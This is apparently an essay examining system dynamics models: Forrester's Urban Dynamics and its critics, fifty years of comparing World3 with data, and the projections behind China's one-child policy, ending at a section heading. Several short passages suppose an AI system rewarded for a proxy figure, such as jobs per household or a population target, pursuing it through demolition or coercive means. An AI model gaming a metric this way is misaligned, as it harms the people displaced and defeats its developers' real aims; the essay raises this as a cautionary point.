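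Rider agreed with Forrester that restricting construction and demolishing more slum housing would drive out the poor, because they could not find adequate homes. But he found that this would have little effect on the number of jobs, upward mobility or the arrival of skilled workers. His result resembles the last row of the table, where the ratio of jobs to households improves only because 5,132 households have left. Rider's result also comes from a simulation rather than from observing an actual demolition, so it does not prove Forrester wrong, but it shows that Forrester's conclusion about jobs can fail in a model that also predicts the poor would leave.

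Detroit is a harder case for Forrester because it is a real example. Jarzynka, then a master's student in public policy, describes how the city built little public housing, cleared slums and zoned large tracts near transport for business. It also had a highly skilled workforce. Yet car makers moved to places with cheaper labour and their suppliers followed. The city ended up with 60,000 empty lots, and businesses did not come even though land was available.

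Forrester's model does not include race, and Jarzynka thought this might be why it could not produce a city like Detroit. Lenders had denied federally backed mortgages to Black residents, and trade guilds had excluded them from apprenticeships. As a rough substitute for race, she strengthened the model's only measure of class prejudice. In the original, the city is 20 per cent less attractive to skilled workers when the underemployed are as numerous as they are than when the underemployed are half as numerous. She increased this drop to 50 per cent and made managers respond in the same way. The population of every group fell by at least a tenth, and much of the land emptied.

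Jarzynka took this as support for the model, since a small change had reproduced Detroit. But the result also weakens the case for demolition, because it shows that empty land doesn't always attract employers. She left the change out when she tested housing policies because she had no realistic figure for the strength of the prejudice, so her tests cannot show whether demolition would help a city like Detroit.

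### Empty buildings that nobody could live in

Her other main objection is that Forrester put all low-income housing into one stock, including buildings unfit to live in. His simulated city therefore has more low-income homes than low-income households, and any programme that builds more looks pointless from the start.

A member of New York's city government had raised the same difficulty with Forrester in person. "I come from Harlem," he said, "and there's certainly not too much housing in Harlem." Forrester recalled that after several hours of discussion the man changed his mind and produced a report on empty and abandoned housing in every borough. Forrester had meant that there was more housing than the local economy could maintain. Abandoned buildings are evidence for that claim, but they don't show that a family looking for a home could have found one.

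Jarzynka moved unlivable housing into a separate stock and let only livable homes attract migrants. The simulated poor now faced a housing shortage, as they did in many real cities. Demolishing 5 per cent of the unlivable buildings each year brought the city almost no benefit. Forrester had tested a somewhat different policy, which also demolished occupied homes. The comparison suggests that the benefits in his model came largely from removing those homes.

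She also questioned the model's assumption that housing programmes draw extra people to the city. Cities had long waiting lists for subsidised homes, so newcomers could not count on getting one, and studies of housing moves suggested that the cheapest vacant homes usually went to people already living in the city. When she removed the effect, however, the results kept the same shape, so the figure may be wrong but makes little difference to them.

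Most of Forrester's conclusions held. Every programme that built housing still worsened employment. Jarzynka had begun as an opponent, and in her longer master's essay she explains that her grandmother lived in public housing for over 20 years and could have afforded nothing else. She nevertheless concluded that her challenges mostly reinforced Forrester's model. Her agreement is not independent confirmation, because she kept nearly all of his equations. She also found that giving 2 per cent of the underemployed a rent voucher each year, so that they could use existing homes, eased the shortage without worsening employment.

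### Whose welfare counts

Evidence could settle these objections about causes, since researchers can find out whether employers take cleared land and how many poor families move to a city for its housing. A separate question, which such evidence can't settle, is whether a policy is good if it improves a city by making poor people leave. The man from Harlem objected on this ground too, calling Forrester's proposal "just another way to trample on the rights of the poor people."

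Jarzynka argues that Forrester judged success by how the city used its land and by its mix of skilled and underemployed people. She would have given more weight to living conditions and to the near future. Forrester could answer that he also considered the long-run welfare of the poor, but by his own theory no city can stay much better or worse for any class than the rest of the country. In the table, homes per household multiplied by jobs per household always returns to 0.8 once people have moved. Demolition makes jobs easier to find and homes harder. The poor can gain overall only if more of them rise into skilled work, an effect Rider did not find.

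Urban Dynamics models a single city and doesn't count people after they leave, so pushing a family out through demolition improves the city's figures, whatever happens to the family next. An AI system that developers reward for raising the number of jobs per household could also choose demolition. Even if it understood migration perfectly, it could demolish 10,000 homes and raise the figure from 80 to 84 jobs per 100 households without creating a job. Better reasoning about feedback would make it more effective at this. To prevent it, the developers would have to count the people who left.

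The model's boundary matters even more for national policy. In October 1970 Forrester presented his argument to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, whose members legislate for every city at once. Jarzynka points out that a federal programme that builds homes everywhere does not make any one city more attractive than the others. Suppose every city in the example adds 10 per cent more homes without using business land. Attractiveness elsewhere rises from 0.8 to 0.88, nobody has a reason to move, and each city keeps 80 jobs per 100 households. The objection that housing uses up business land would remain, but the objection about migration would largely disappear. Forrester told the subcommittee that urban programmes succeed only if they raise the quality of life in the country as a whole, but a model of one city cannot test whether they do.

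### Five places that used the ideas

The defenders' strongest argument is that local officials found the model useful. Louis Alfeld, who directed MIT's work on urban dynamics from 1970 to 1975, describes five applications in a 1995 article, *Urban dynamics—The first fifty years*.

In Lowell, Massachusetts, an old mill town with 12 per cent unemployment, city leaders embraced the idea that land for jobs was precious. The school board had been using an empty factory as a high school and could have bought it cheaply. Instead, it moved the pupils out to free the building for industry, and six months later Wang Industries bought it and brought 1,000 jobs. This is Alfeld's strongest example because the decision led directly to the jobs, but it concerned a factory rather than housing. He admits that nobody could separate the model's effect on Lowell from everything else happening there, but he maintains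 that it helped: "We who worked there know that it did."

Boston's planners took little notice. Alfeld's group reviewed their ten-year plan and warned that it would create well-paid office jobs for commuters, while poor residents without the skills for those jobs would live nearby in ageing housing. The group thought Boston's traditional neighbourhoods were unlikely to be cleared, so it recommended repairing their housing and creating jobs for people with low incomes. Alfeld believes the warning came true, though he offers no figures. He became planning director of the city of Marlborough and based a plan for repairs, parking and land purchases on the theory, without ever mentioning it. He reports visible improvement within a few years.

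Concord, the small town where Forrester and Alfeld both lived, used the attractiveness mechanism to try to stop growth. Residents concluded from simple models that they had to choose which drawbacks to accept. The town bought land that developers could have built on and limited its utility network. Its population grew only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990, while the price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000. Alfeld counts this as a success, and it was one for people who already owned houses, but he also says that most young families could no longer afford to move there.

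The fifth client was a property developer, an ITT subsidiary that was building a new town, Palm Coast, in Florida. It wanted to convince state officials that it didn't need to build all the affordable housing at the start, because older houses would become cheaper over the decades. Alfeld says the modelling intensified before hearings and lapsed once the developer had its permits. By 1992 the town had 24,900 residents and was on target, but the developer controlled construction and so could do a lot to meet its own target.

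The mechanism was thus flexible enough to support a mill town's effort to attract jobs, a suburb's effort to keep out newcomers and a company's effort to get permits. Officials in the five applications never carried out the large-scale demolition of slum housing that made the book notorious, so these cases provide little evidence of whether demolition would work.

### What the federal government did

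HUD gave Alfeld's group $210,000 for a two-year study to validate the model, which included the work in Lowell, and insisted that the advisory committee include some of the model's harshest critics. The committee would not accept relationships without published data or references to the research literature, which ruled out almost everything. When the modellers asked for alternative hypotheses, HUD replied that failing to correct a weak hypothesis did not mean accepting it. Alfeld complained that the members never took the time to learn the method. He also conceded that the computers of the day prevented them from testing their own ideas, and that there were no hard data on Lowell's past housing and employment beyond the census and some newspaper stories.

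HUD decided that the group had nothing to offer. Alfeld, who had good reason to claim influence, wrote that Washington then ignored the model for a quarter century. In *Towards housing system dynamics* (2014), Eskinasi still found no systematic cooperation between system dynamics and housing policy research.

Federal policy moved in a direction Forrester might have welcomed. In January 1973 the Nixon administration suspended new commitments under its main programmes for subsidised housing. But HUD was disputing the model's assumptions that same year, so the model is unlikely to have been the reason for the decision. Later, under the HOPE VI programme, the government demolished run-down public housing and replaced only part of it. By June 2003 it had demolished or marked for demolition 76,393 homes and had built or renovated 44,871. Jarzynka traces the programme to a national commission on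 distressed public housing, not to Forrester.

The congressional testimony and the HUD grant show that officials heard the argument and paid to have it examined. They do not show that any federal official cut a housing programme because of the model. Forrester may have helped make opposition to public housing more respectable, but showing that would take evidence from the people who made the decisions. He did not claim that kind of influence. When the interviewer asked whether he had written to the president about his economic ideas, he said he had not, because the chance of having any influence was close to zero.

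## World3 and The Limits to Growth: fifty years of comparison with data

A model of the whole world avoids a problem with models of a single city, in which people who leave disappear from the figures. Forrester published a world model, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) says global modelling began with it. The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists, then commissioned a larger model, World3, from a team at MIT led by Dennis Meadows. The team described the model's results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies in some 30 languages. The book's ideas reached the planners of China's population policy.

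Researchers have compared World3 with five decades of data, and several have reported a good fit. How much that fit supports the book's warning depends on which of the model's feedback loops were active in those decades.

### How growth turns into decline

World3 has five sectors: population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. Children grow up and have children, after a delay of 15 to 30 years, and factories make the machines for more factories. Balancing loops slow growth as food runs short, resources become harder to extract and pollution damages health and crops, but these loops act late. Persistent pollution takes 20 years to reach the people and fields it harms, so when the damage appears, another 20 years of pollution has yet to take effect. Overuse can also lower the limits to growth, since overworked farmland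 loses fertility.

In the book's best-known scenario, resource depletion stops growth. World3 treats all fuels and minerals as one stock. Extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the stock is left, as Turner (2008) explains in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*.

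A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that industry, if it needed no capital for extraction, could add 10 per cent to its capital each year, and that 7 per cent wears out. If a share $f$ of the capital goes to extraction, then

$$\text{growth rate of capital} = 0.10\,(1-f) - 0.07$$

Capital grows by 2.5 per cent a year when $f$ is 5 per cent and shrinks by 3 per cent a year when $f$ is 60 per cent. It starts to shrink when $f$ passes 30 per cent, although plenty of the resource is still in the ground. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, health services shrink, the death rate rises and the population falls.

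### What the book predicted

The book presented 12 scenarios. In the "standard run", the relationships of 1900 to 1970 continue unchanged. According to the team's technical documentation, industrial output and food per head peak in 2015, population peaks at seven billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level. If the world starts with twice the resources, pollution rather than resource depletion causes the collapse. In a "comprehensive technology" scenario, resources are practically unlimited, industry recycles three-quarters of its materials, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter and crop yields double. Society still collapses, but late in the twenty-first century. In the "stabilized world" scenario, people also choose small families and limit industrial growth, and society does not collapse.

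The team did not offer these dates as forecasts. Its own deadline for the end of growth, barring major change, was 2072.

Many readers nevertheless believed that the book had predicted collapse by 2000. One cause was a table showing how long known reserves would last. If a reserve would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$, it lasts

$$\frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}\ \text{years}$$

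For oil, $s$ was 31 years and $r$ was 3.9 per cent, so the reserves would have lasted 20 years. Five times the reserves would have lasted 50. In the *New York Times* in 1972, three economists, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, mistook such figures for predictions. They also wrote that every simulation ended in collapse, which is false. Turner found that textbooks and a 2002 United Nations report repeated the story that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted a collapse by 2000. Oil has outlasted even the 50 years, mainly because its use grew more slowly than 3.9 per cent a year.

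### Births, technology and a model run backwards

More serious critics examined the equations. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, his 1973 article on World2, Nordhaus argued that the model's population grows faster as people become better off, whereas in real countries birth rates fall as incomes rise. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had varied one influence and held the others fixed.

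Suppose that doubling the food supply per head raises births by 30 per cent and doubling material living standards lowers them by 35 per cent. Someone who looks only at food will conclude that prosperity brings more babies. But if both double, births fall by about 15 per cent, because 1.3 × 0.65 is about 0.85. The reply answers the charge about births but not the one in the article's title. If doubling living standards lowered births by 20 per cent instead of 35, the combined effect would be a slight rise, and only measurement can show which figure is right. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, accuses Nordhaus of again judging equations in isolation in his 1992 criticism of World3.

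In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex added steady technical progress to the model, and the collapse receded. Meadows's team answered that the critics had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems" and had no model of their own.

The two sides got different results largely because they represented technology differently. The economist Allen Kneese and a colleague told Congress in 1973 that the MIT team let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially but let technology improve only in separate steps. Suppose industrial output grows by 4 per cent a year. A single cut of three-quarters in pollution per unit of output keeps total pollution below its starting level for 35 years, after which it continues to rise. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4 per cent every year, total pollution never rises.

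The 2004 update of *The Limits to Growth* used more generous assumptions about technology, with progress of 4 per cent a year. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, reports that under these assumptions the technology scenario ends in a moderate decline, caused by the rising cost of the technology, rather than in collapse. The Sussex group was therefore largely right about the model. It is less clear that the world can keep up such progress. Turner notes that industry has cut its carbon emissions per unit of output for over a century, while total emissions have kept growing.

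Robert Solow and other economists objected that World3 leaves out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and encourage people to find substitutes. Turner answers that the model already includes the effect of prices because the team fitted it to how economies had responded to scarcity. But the team's historical data ended in 1970, before any global shortage of the kind in the standard run, so this defence is weakest for the shortages on which the model's conclusion depends. Herrington has a better reply for pollution, which is that prices cannot restrain it if they leave out the damage it does, and fossil fuels still receive subsidies worth 6.4 per cent of the world's output.

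The Sussex group also tried running the model backwards from 1900 and found that it did not work. This is a poor test, because any model whose stocks drain by a fixed percentage each year will magnify small errors when run in reverse, however good its forward runs are. For example, if pollution drains away at 10 per cent a year and the starting figure is wrong by 1 unit, the error shrinks to 0.35 after ten years forwards but grows to 2.9 after ten years backwards.

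### Small changes that move the collapse

In 1976 the engineers Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three of World3's industrial parameters by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards and reported that the collapse disappeared. Turner repeated the experiment and looked at more of the output. Industrial output per head stayed level for decades and then fell, so the change had only delayed the collapse.

The pattern stayed the same in this test, but the date changed. An error of 10 per cent in three numbers is small for a model of the whole world, and Donella Meadows herself later described some of World3's parameters as pure guesses. The date matters because a government with decades to prepare would choose different policies from one with a few years.

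Turner also argues that a model as sensitive as the critics say could not have matched 40 years of data. This does not follow, because a parameter may have little effect while resources are plentiful and a large effect when they run short. For example, the steep rise of the extraction share in the formula for capital growth affects nothing until about half the resource stock has gone.

### Turner's comparisons

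Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, made the first comprehensive comparison in 2008, using data for 1970 to 2000 and three of the original scenarios. Most of what World3 computes has no exact counterpart in official statistics, so he chose stand-ins and scaled most of them to equal the model's figure in 1970. The percentages show how far each scenario was above or below the data in 2000.

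| Quantity | Stand-in | Standard run | Standard run, rate of change | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN figures | 0 | +25 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | UN figures | +15 | −15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | UN figures | +40 | +70 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per head | Calories supplied | −5 | −30 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per head | UN production index | +5 | +10 | +35 | +10 |
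| Services per head | Electricity use, literacy | −5 to +30 | +25 to +470 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels, high and low estimates | −25 to −5 | +80 to +415 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million | +15 | +80 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run fits the data best. Turner allowed a margin of 20 per cent for levels and 50 per cent for rates of change, and most of the run's levels fall within the margin. Its rates of change fit less well, with the death rate, resources, pollution and at least one of the proxies for services outside the margin.

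World3's standard run has too many births and too many deaths, but the errors cancel, so its population matches the data. This finding, from Turner's own results, is a counterexample to his argument that a serious flaw in one part of the model would have spread through its feedback loops and spoiled the match elsewhere.

How well the standard run matches the pollution data depends heavily on the baseline Turner chose for carbon dioxide. The concentration rose 13 per cent, from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 370 in 2000. World3 starts with no pollution in 1900, so Turner subtracted the 1900 level of about 300, and the remainder grew 2.7 times. In the standard run, pollution more than triples. If he had subtracted the pre-industrial level of 280 instead, the remainder would have grown slightly less than twofold. His choice is reasonable, but carbon dioxide is only one pollutant.

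The other two scenarios fit the data poorly, but both assume sweeping changes in technology or behaviour in the 1970s that governments and industry did not make. The poor fit therefore confirms only that these changes did not happen, and cannot show what effects they would have had.

Most importantly, the loops that cause the collapse had hardly begun to act by 2000. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the fossil fuel was still in the ground, so extraction would still have been taking only the minimum 5 per cent of capital. Pollution was two or three times its 1970 level, and in World3 it has to reach 40 times that level to cut life expectancy by a tenth. The comparison was therefore almost entirely a test of the loops that produce growth. Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or separate evidence about the thresholds.

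He looked for such evidence in 2014. His update extended most of the data to 2010, though the industrial output data ended in 2007, and he compared the curves by eye without recalculating the errors. More usefully, he checked the link between depletion and extraction costs. Oil producers got back 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they used, which implies that extraction used 5 to 10 per cent of all energy. If extraction takes roughly the same share of capital, this agrees with World3's figure for a half-depleted resource. This is the best test in this literature because it examines a causal link on its own. But it covers only the start of the cost curve, and the collapse in World3 depends on the steep part.

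Turner also tested what would happen if new techniques kept oil and gas cheap to extract for longer. The collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. He doubted that other energy sources could take over in time, though he had written in 2008 that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would be broadly equivalent, in World3, to having unlimited resources. The standard run would then no longer apply, and any limit would have to come from pollution, food or something else.

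Turner concluded in 2014 that the early stages of collapse might come within a decade or might already have begun. In the standard run, industrial output per head starts to fall steeply in about 2015. In *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014), the economist John Quiggin described this as "a pretty big call" with 2015 less than four months away. Quiggin was treating a scenario's date as a forecast, but Turner had invited that reading by asking whether the financial crisis was the beginning of the collapse.

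### Herrington's four scenarios

Gaya Herrington, an analyst at the accounting firm KPMG, repeated the comparison with data ending between 2015 and 2020. She used the 2004 version of World3, adjusted to fit later data, and added a scenario with twice the resources. She compared ten quantities, two of them new: human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of the land needed to support what people consume). She also used some new stand-ins, including plastic production for pollution, investment in buildings and machinery for industrial output, and spending on health and education for services.

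For each quantity, Herrington identified the scenario closest to the data, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology came closest seven times, double resources six, the standard run four and the stabilized world three. Two quantities matched no scenario. Herrington warns that one more year of data could change some of these results, because the scenarios often differ little before 2020. Growth stops by about 2030 in both double resources and comprehensive technology, but a collapse follows only in double resources.

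The scenarios had already begun to diverge on industrial output, and there the standard run failed the first real test of a turning point in this series of studies. Its output per head had almost stopped changing over the last five years of the comparison, while both proxies for the real figure kept rising.

Food supply per head was falling in all four scenarios while it rose in the real world. The scenarios' errors in its rate of change run from −193 to −342 per cent, where −100 per cent would mean that a scenario's supply stayed level. Herrington explains that such percentages become inflated when the data hardly change, which accounts for the size of the errors but not their direction.

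### Fitting World3 again

Turner and Herrington used the scenarios unchanged. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series covering up to 50 years: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resource use, services, human welfare and the ecological footprint. The proxies for these variables were mostly like Herrington's, with carbon dioxide for pollution, fossil fuel consumption for resources and an education index for services. A computer program tried a range of values for each parameter in turn, kept the one that gave the smallest total error, and repeated the process.

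They measured error as the square root of the mean squared error, divided by the average of the data. The weighted error over all eight series fell 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The fit improved most for industrial output and pollution. It worsened for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled. The error for food was 1.11. The team compared yearly growth rates for food, so the model typically missed by more than the average growth rate.

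Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force became 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1. The time pollution takes to do harm rose from 20 years to over 110, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. A program that only minimises error will accept such values, just as Barlas's imaginary analyst accepted a false birth rate because it produced the right cycles.

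The recalibrated model still overshoots. Industry, food and population collapse between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion, and pollution peaks much later. But the date of a collapse through depletion depends on the size of the resource stock, which the data do not determine. When the team started the search from twice the original stock, the search ended at a larger figure with a slightly smaller total error.

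Nebel and colleagues found that their production index had grown more slowly in recent years but had not reached a turning point. Welfare began falling after 2019 and education in 2021, and the death rate rose in 2020. The team treats these changes as possible signs of the decline that World3 projects, but the COVID-19 pandemic is a simpler explanation, and the team acknowledges that the model cannot reproduce short crises. It also warns that the model's links hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. If so, World3 can at most indicate that growth will end, and its projections of what follows have little support.

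### Would a straight line have done as well?

These three researchers and teams compared World3's scenarios with one another, but not with a forecast that uses no theory. Turner noticed that most of his series were smooth enough to resemble quadratic curves, and such series are easy to extrapolate.

A forecaster in 1970 who knew only the figures for 1960 and 1970 could have extended them in a straight line or assumed that the percentage growth rate would stay the same. The table compares the errors in these two forecasts for 2000 with those of the standard run.

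| Quantity | Observed in 2000 | Standard run | Straight line | Constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.1 billion | 0% | −7% | +10% |
| Carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million | 70 | +15% | −25% | +30% |

World3 forecast both population and carbon dioxide more accurately than the two simple methods, especially carbon dioxide. For population, though, both simple methods come well within Turner's margin of 20 per cent. For resources, the margin is so wide that even a forecast based on nobody burning any fossil fuel after 1970 would have fallen within it. Its figure for what remained in 2000 would have been only 5 to 14 per cent too high, while the standard run's figure was 5 to 25 per cent too low.

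The advantage on population did not last. By 2022 the world had about 8 billion people. The straight line gives 7.2 billion, the standard run never goes above 7 billion, and constant growth gives 10.6 billion, by far the worst estimate. A forecast therefore needed some way to slow growth, but the feedback loops in World3 slowed it too much.

An AI trained to forecast the world of 2000 from data up to 1970 would earn almost as much reward for extrapolating the population figures as for reasoning about feedback. Cases in which a stock has already peaked, such as past epidemics or collapsed fisheries, would be better for training.

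### What fifty years of data can settle

The standard run has failed as a forecast of when things would happen. Industrial output per head did not start falling steeply in 2015, and the population passed its predicted peak long before 2030. The run put pollution in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level, which by Turner's measure means about 580 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was about 425 in 2024 and rising by roughly 3 a year, too slowly to reach 580 by 2035.

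The data neither confirm nor rule out a collapse later this century, so the book's claim about the pattern remains open. *The Limits to Growth* was right that population, industry and carbon dioxide would keep growing for decades and that population growth would slow. It was also early in treating persistent pollution as a global limit, although direct measurements of the causes and effects of climate change give much better grounds for concern about carbon dioxide than World3 does.

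The next few years will provide a better test. Growth stops by about 2030 in the two scenarios that Herrington found closest, and collapse is under way by then in the recalibrated model. If industrial output per head is still rising in the mid-2030s, all three will have failed too. Someone could then fit World3 to the new data and move the peak again, as the earlier revisions did. Its defenders could rule that out now by naming a date after which, if growth continued, they would abandon the model's structure and not just its parameters. The book's own deadline for the end of growth, 2072, is too far off to help anyone deciding on policy today.

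## China's population projections and the one-child policy

World3 calculates births from food supply, living standards and other conditions inside the model. In the late 1970s, a group of Chinese missile scientists adopted the fear of overpopulation that *The Limits to Growth* had helped to spread, but births in their population model did not depend on any of these conditions. Their leader, Song Jian, calculated that China could have 4.26 billion people by 2080. In September 1980, the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child. According to Gu and Cai (2011), this soon became compulsory for most couples.

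### From missiles to birth rates

Song had studied cybernetics and military science in Moscow. During the Cultural Revolution, military officials sent him to a rocket base in the Gobi desert to keep him out of the turmoil, according to a news feature that Wenxuecity (2024) reposted. China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011), a state media profile, credits him with work on the control systems of several missiles.

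In 1975 he visited the University of Twente in the Netherlands and met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder. Warnings about the world's limited resources had inspired Olsder and other mathematicians to apply their methods to birth rates. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* quotes the problem Olsder and a co-author had set themselves, which was to "steer" a population from one age profile to another as quickly as possible by choosing the birth rate.

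The two men met again at a conference in Finland in 1978. Song later wrote that on this trip he "happened to learn" how European scientists were applying systems analysis to population. He also wrote that British scientists thought Britain's 56 million people were far too many. Catholic Exchange, a religious site hostile to the policy, reported both remarks, but they are Song's own words and match Olsder's memory.

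Olsder's problem belongs to optimal control, a branch of engineering. The engineer knows the equations a system obeys and looks for the input that best achieves a goal. That input might be the angle of a missile's fin, but in the population problem it was the number of births per woman. A mathematics database lists Song's English account of the method, *Some developments in mathematical demography* (1982), under control systems.

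Song's team departed from system dynamics as Forrester practised it. They modelled the population without modelling people's reasons for having children, and treated the birth rate as something for the state to decide. Susan Greenhalgh, the anthropologist who has done the most to reconstruct the episode, writes in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily".

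### A century of age groups

In a model of this kind, each age group is a stock. Births add to the youngest group, deaths reduce every group, and survivors move into the next group as they age. A rough version needs only three groups. Suppose that in 1980 China has 530 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49 and 150 million aged 50 to 74, which is close to the real figures. Every 25 years, the two younger groups move up one place and the oldest dies.

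If mothers are on average 27 and a half when they give birth, about nine-tenths of the next generation's parents come from the people now under 25, and one-tenth from the group above them. A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman, because some children die and slightly more boys than girls are born. With $F$ births per woman, $Y$ people under 25 and $M$ people aged 25 to 49, the number under 25 at the next step is

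$$Y_{\text{next}} = \frac{F}{2.1}\,(0.9\,Y + 0.1\,M)$$

At three births per woman, the first step gives 3/2.1 × 507 million, or 724 million young people. The table shows the total population in billions.

| Births per woman | 2005 | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 1.55 | 2.26 | 3.13 | 4.35 |
| 2 throughout | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| 1 throughout | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
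| Falling: 2.3, 1.8, 1.6, then 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.11 |

Song's arithmetic was sound. The first row comes within about 2 per cent of Song's 4.26 billion and gives about 2.9 billion for 2050. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) reports that Song and a colleague had projected just over 3 billion for that year.

His method also captured a delay that officials could easily have missed. At two births per woman, slightly too few to replace the parents, the population would still grow by half before peaking, because so many people in 1980 had not yet had children.

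Song's group claimed that the best population for China, which already had nearly a billion people, was 700 million or less by about 2080. In the table, two births per woman lead to almost twice that target in 2080, and one birth leads to a third of it. The one-birth figure is probably too low, since nobody in the rough version lives past 75. The group concluded that fertility had to be closer to one birth per woman than to two.

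### Fertility had already fallen

Song's figure of three births per woman was out of date when he presented it. Gu and Cai put China's fertility at 5.81 births per woman in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978, one of the fastest declines any country has recorded. The CIA's *China's 1 Billion*, using Chinese data, shows the birth rate almost halving, from 33.6 per thousand people in 1970 to 17.9 in 1979.

The state caused much of this fall. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Officials made women wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside, required four years between births, and allowed two children in the cities and three in the countryside. Local enforcers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed them to have abortions if they became pregnant without permission. Economic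 modernisation and better access to contraceptives also contributed somewhat.

The missing loop involved more than people having fewer children as they get richer. Population growth had alarmed the government, which had restricted births, and growth had slowed. This balancing loop had been operating for most of a decade, so the realistic alternative to a one-child limit was the limits already in force rather than three births per woman for a century.

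Income and schooling also affected birth rates. Whyte, Wang and Cai found that in 16 countries that had birth rates like China's in 1970 and did not force people to limit births, the average rate fell from 35.6 per thousand to 22 by 1998. The last row of the table shows roughly what happens if fertility keeps falling without restrictions. The population peaks near 1.6 billion, and a critic of the policy writing in the Taipei Times (2023) thinks China would have reached the same peak without any restrictions.

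Fertility rose instead of falling in 1981 and 1982, soon after the one-child limit began. Whyte, Wang and Cai point out that officials concentrated on the number of births and neglected the "later" part of the old campaign, while a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, and earlier marriage accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981. The demographer Ma Yingtong also blames the severity of the limit, which most families would not accept. In 1984 the government let most rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second.

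None of this could happen in Song's model, where births per woman are whatever the planner sets them to.

### A target with no people in it

Even if Song had modelled fertility perfectly, he would still have been aiming for a population of 700 million. That target measures only the number of people, not how they live or how they are treated. Greenhalgh (2009) writes in *The Chinese biopolitical* that the government relied on the defence scientists' research and declared a one-child limit "the only solution", regardless of the social harm.

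The policy did enormous harm. Whyte, Wang and Cai cite official statistics showing that in 1983 alone, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Children born outside the plan became what Greenhalgh calls legal nonpersons, without citizenship rights or state benefits. Many couples who were allowed only one child made sure it was a boy. The Indian news site Udayavani reports that the sex ratio at birth rose from 106 boys for every 100 girls to 120, and to 130 in some provinces.

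In 1979 the demographer Liang Zhongtang proposed a gentler policy: a limit of two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. Goodkind notes that Bongaarts and Greenhalgh later calculated that this could have kept the population under the official ceiling of 1.2 billion in 2000. But anyone who accepted 700 million as the goal had to reject Liang's plan, since two births per woman would leave China far above that number in 2080. The projection showed how big the population would be under each policy, but it supported a one-child limit only when combined with the 700 million target.

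As with demolition in *Urban Dynamics*, a better understanding of feedback could have helped an AI rewarded for reaching such a target to pursue it more effectively, for example by keeping the late marriage rule.

### Numbers that few officials could check

Other specialists might have caught both faults, but China had few left. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which reproduces a notice of Greenhalgh's book from *Science*, describes demography as all but destroyed under Mao, while defence scientists had kept working. Song was also a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, and had access to computers.

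Greenhalgh argues in the 2005 article, and at greater length in *Just One Child* (2008), that these advantages let Song redefine the population problem and persuade China's leaders that his solution was the only one. In her account for Marketplace (2010), his computer projections dazzled people at the meetings where he presented them. After years of settling such questions by ideology, leaders wanted to make decisions scientifically, and a rocket engineer's calculation looked scientific to them. She grants that this helped break a political deadlock over population.

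The results spread quickly. The bibliography in Tamás Kocsis's Hungarian translation of an earlier article by Greenhalgh lists a report by Song's team dated 31 January 1980, a state news agency story about scientists' population forecasts on 13 February and an article by the team in the *People's Daily* on 7 March. The economist Tian Xueyuan, who co-wrote the *People's Daily* article, recalls that he took part in the Party leadership's meetings on population that year and drafted the resulting report, so officials were getting advice on the projections from one of the people who had published them.

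The figures were misleadingly precise. In the rough version above, lowering fertility from 3 to 2.9 reduces the total for 2080 to 3.9 billion, and raising it to 3.1 increases the total to 4.8 billion. Nobody could forecast Chinese fertility to within a tenth of a birth for a hundred years, so the last two digits of 4.26 billion gave officials no information about China, though they made the figure look like a measurement. The foreword to Keyfitz's *Population and Employment in China* (1982) calls knowledge of the country's demography at the time "remarkably inadequate".

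An official who knew no mathematics could have asked why the team assumed three births per woman when the latest figure was lower and the rate was falling. But to ask this in 1980, the official would have needed the fertility figures, someone independent to interpret them, and the confidence to challenge a celebrated scientist.

### Did the model change the decision?

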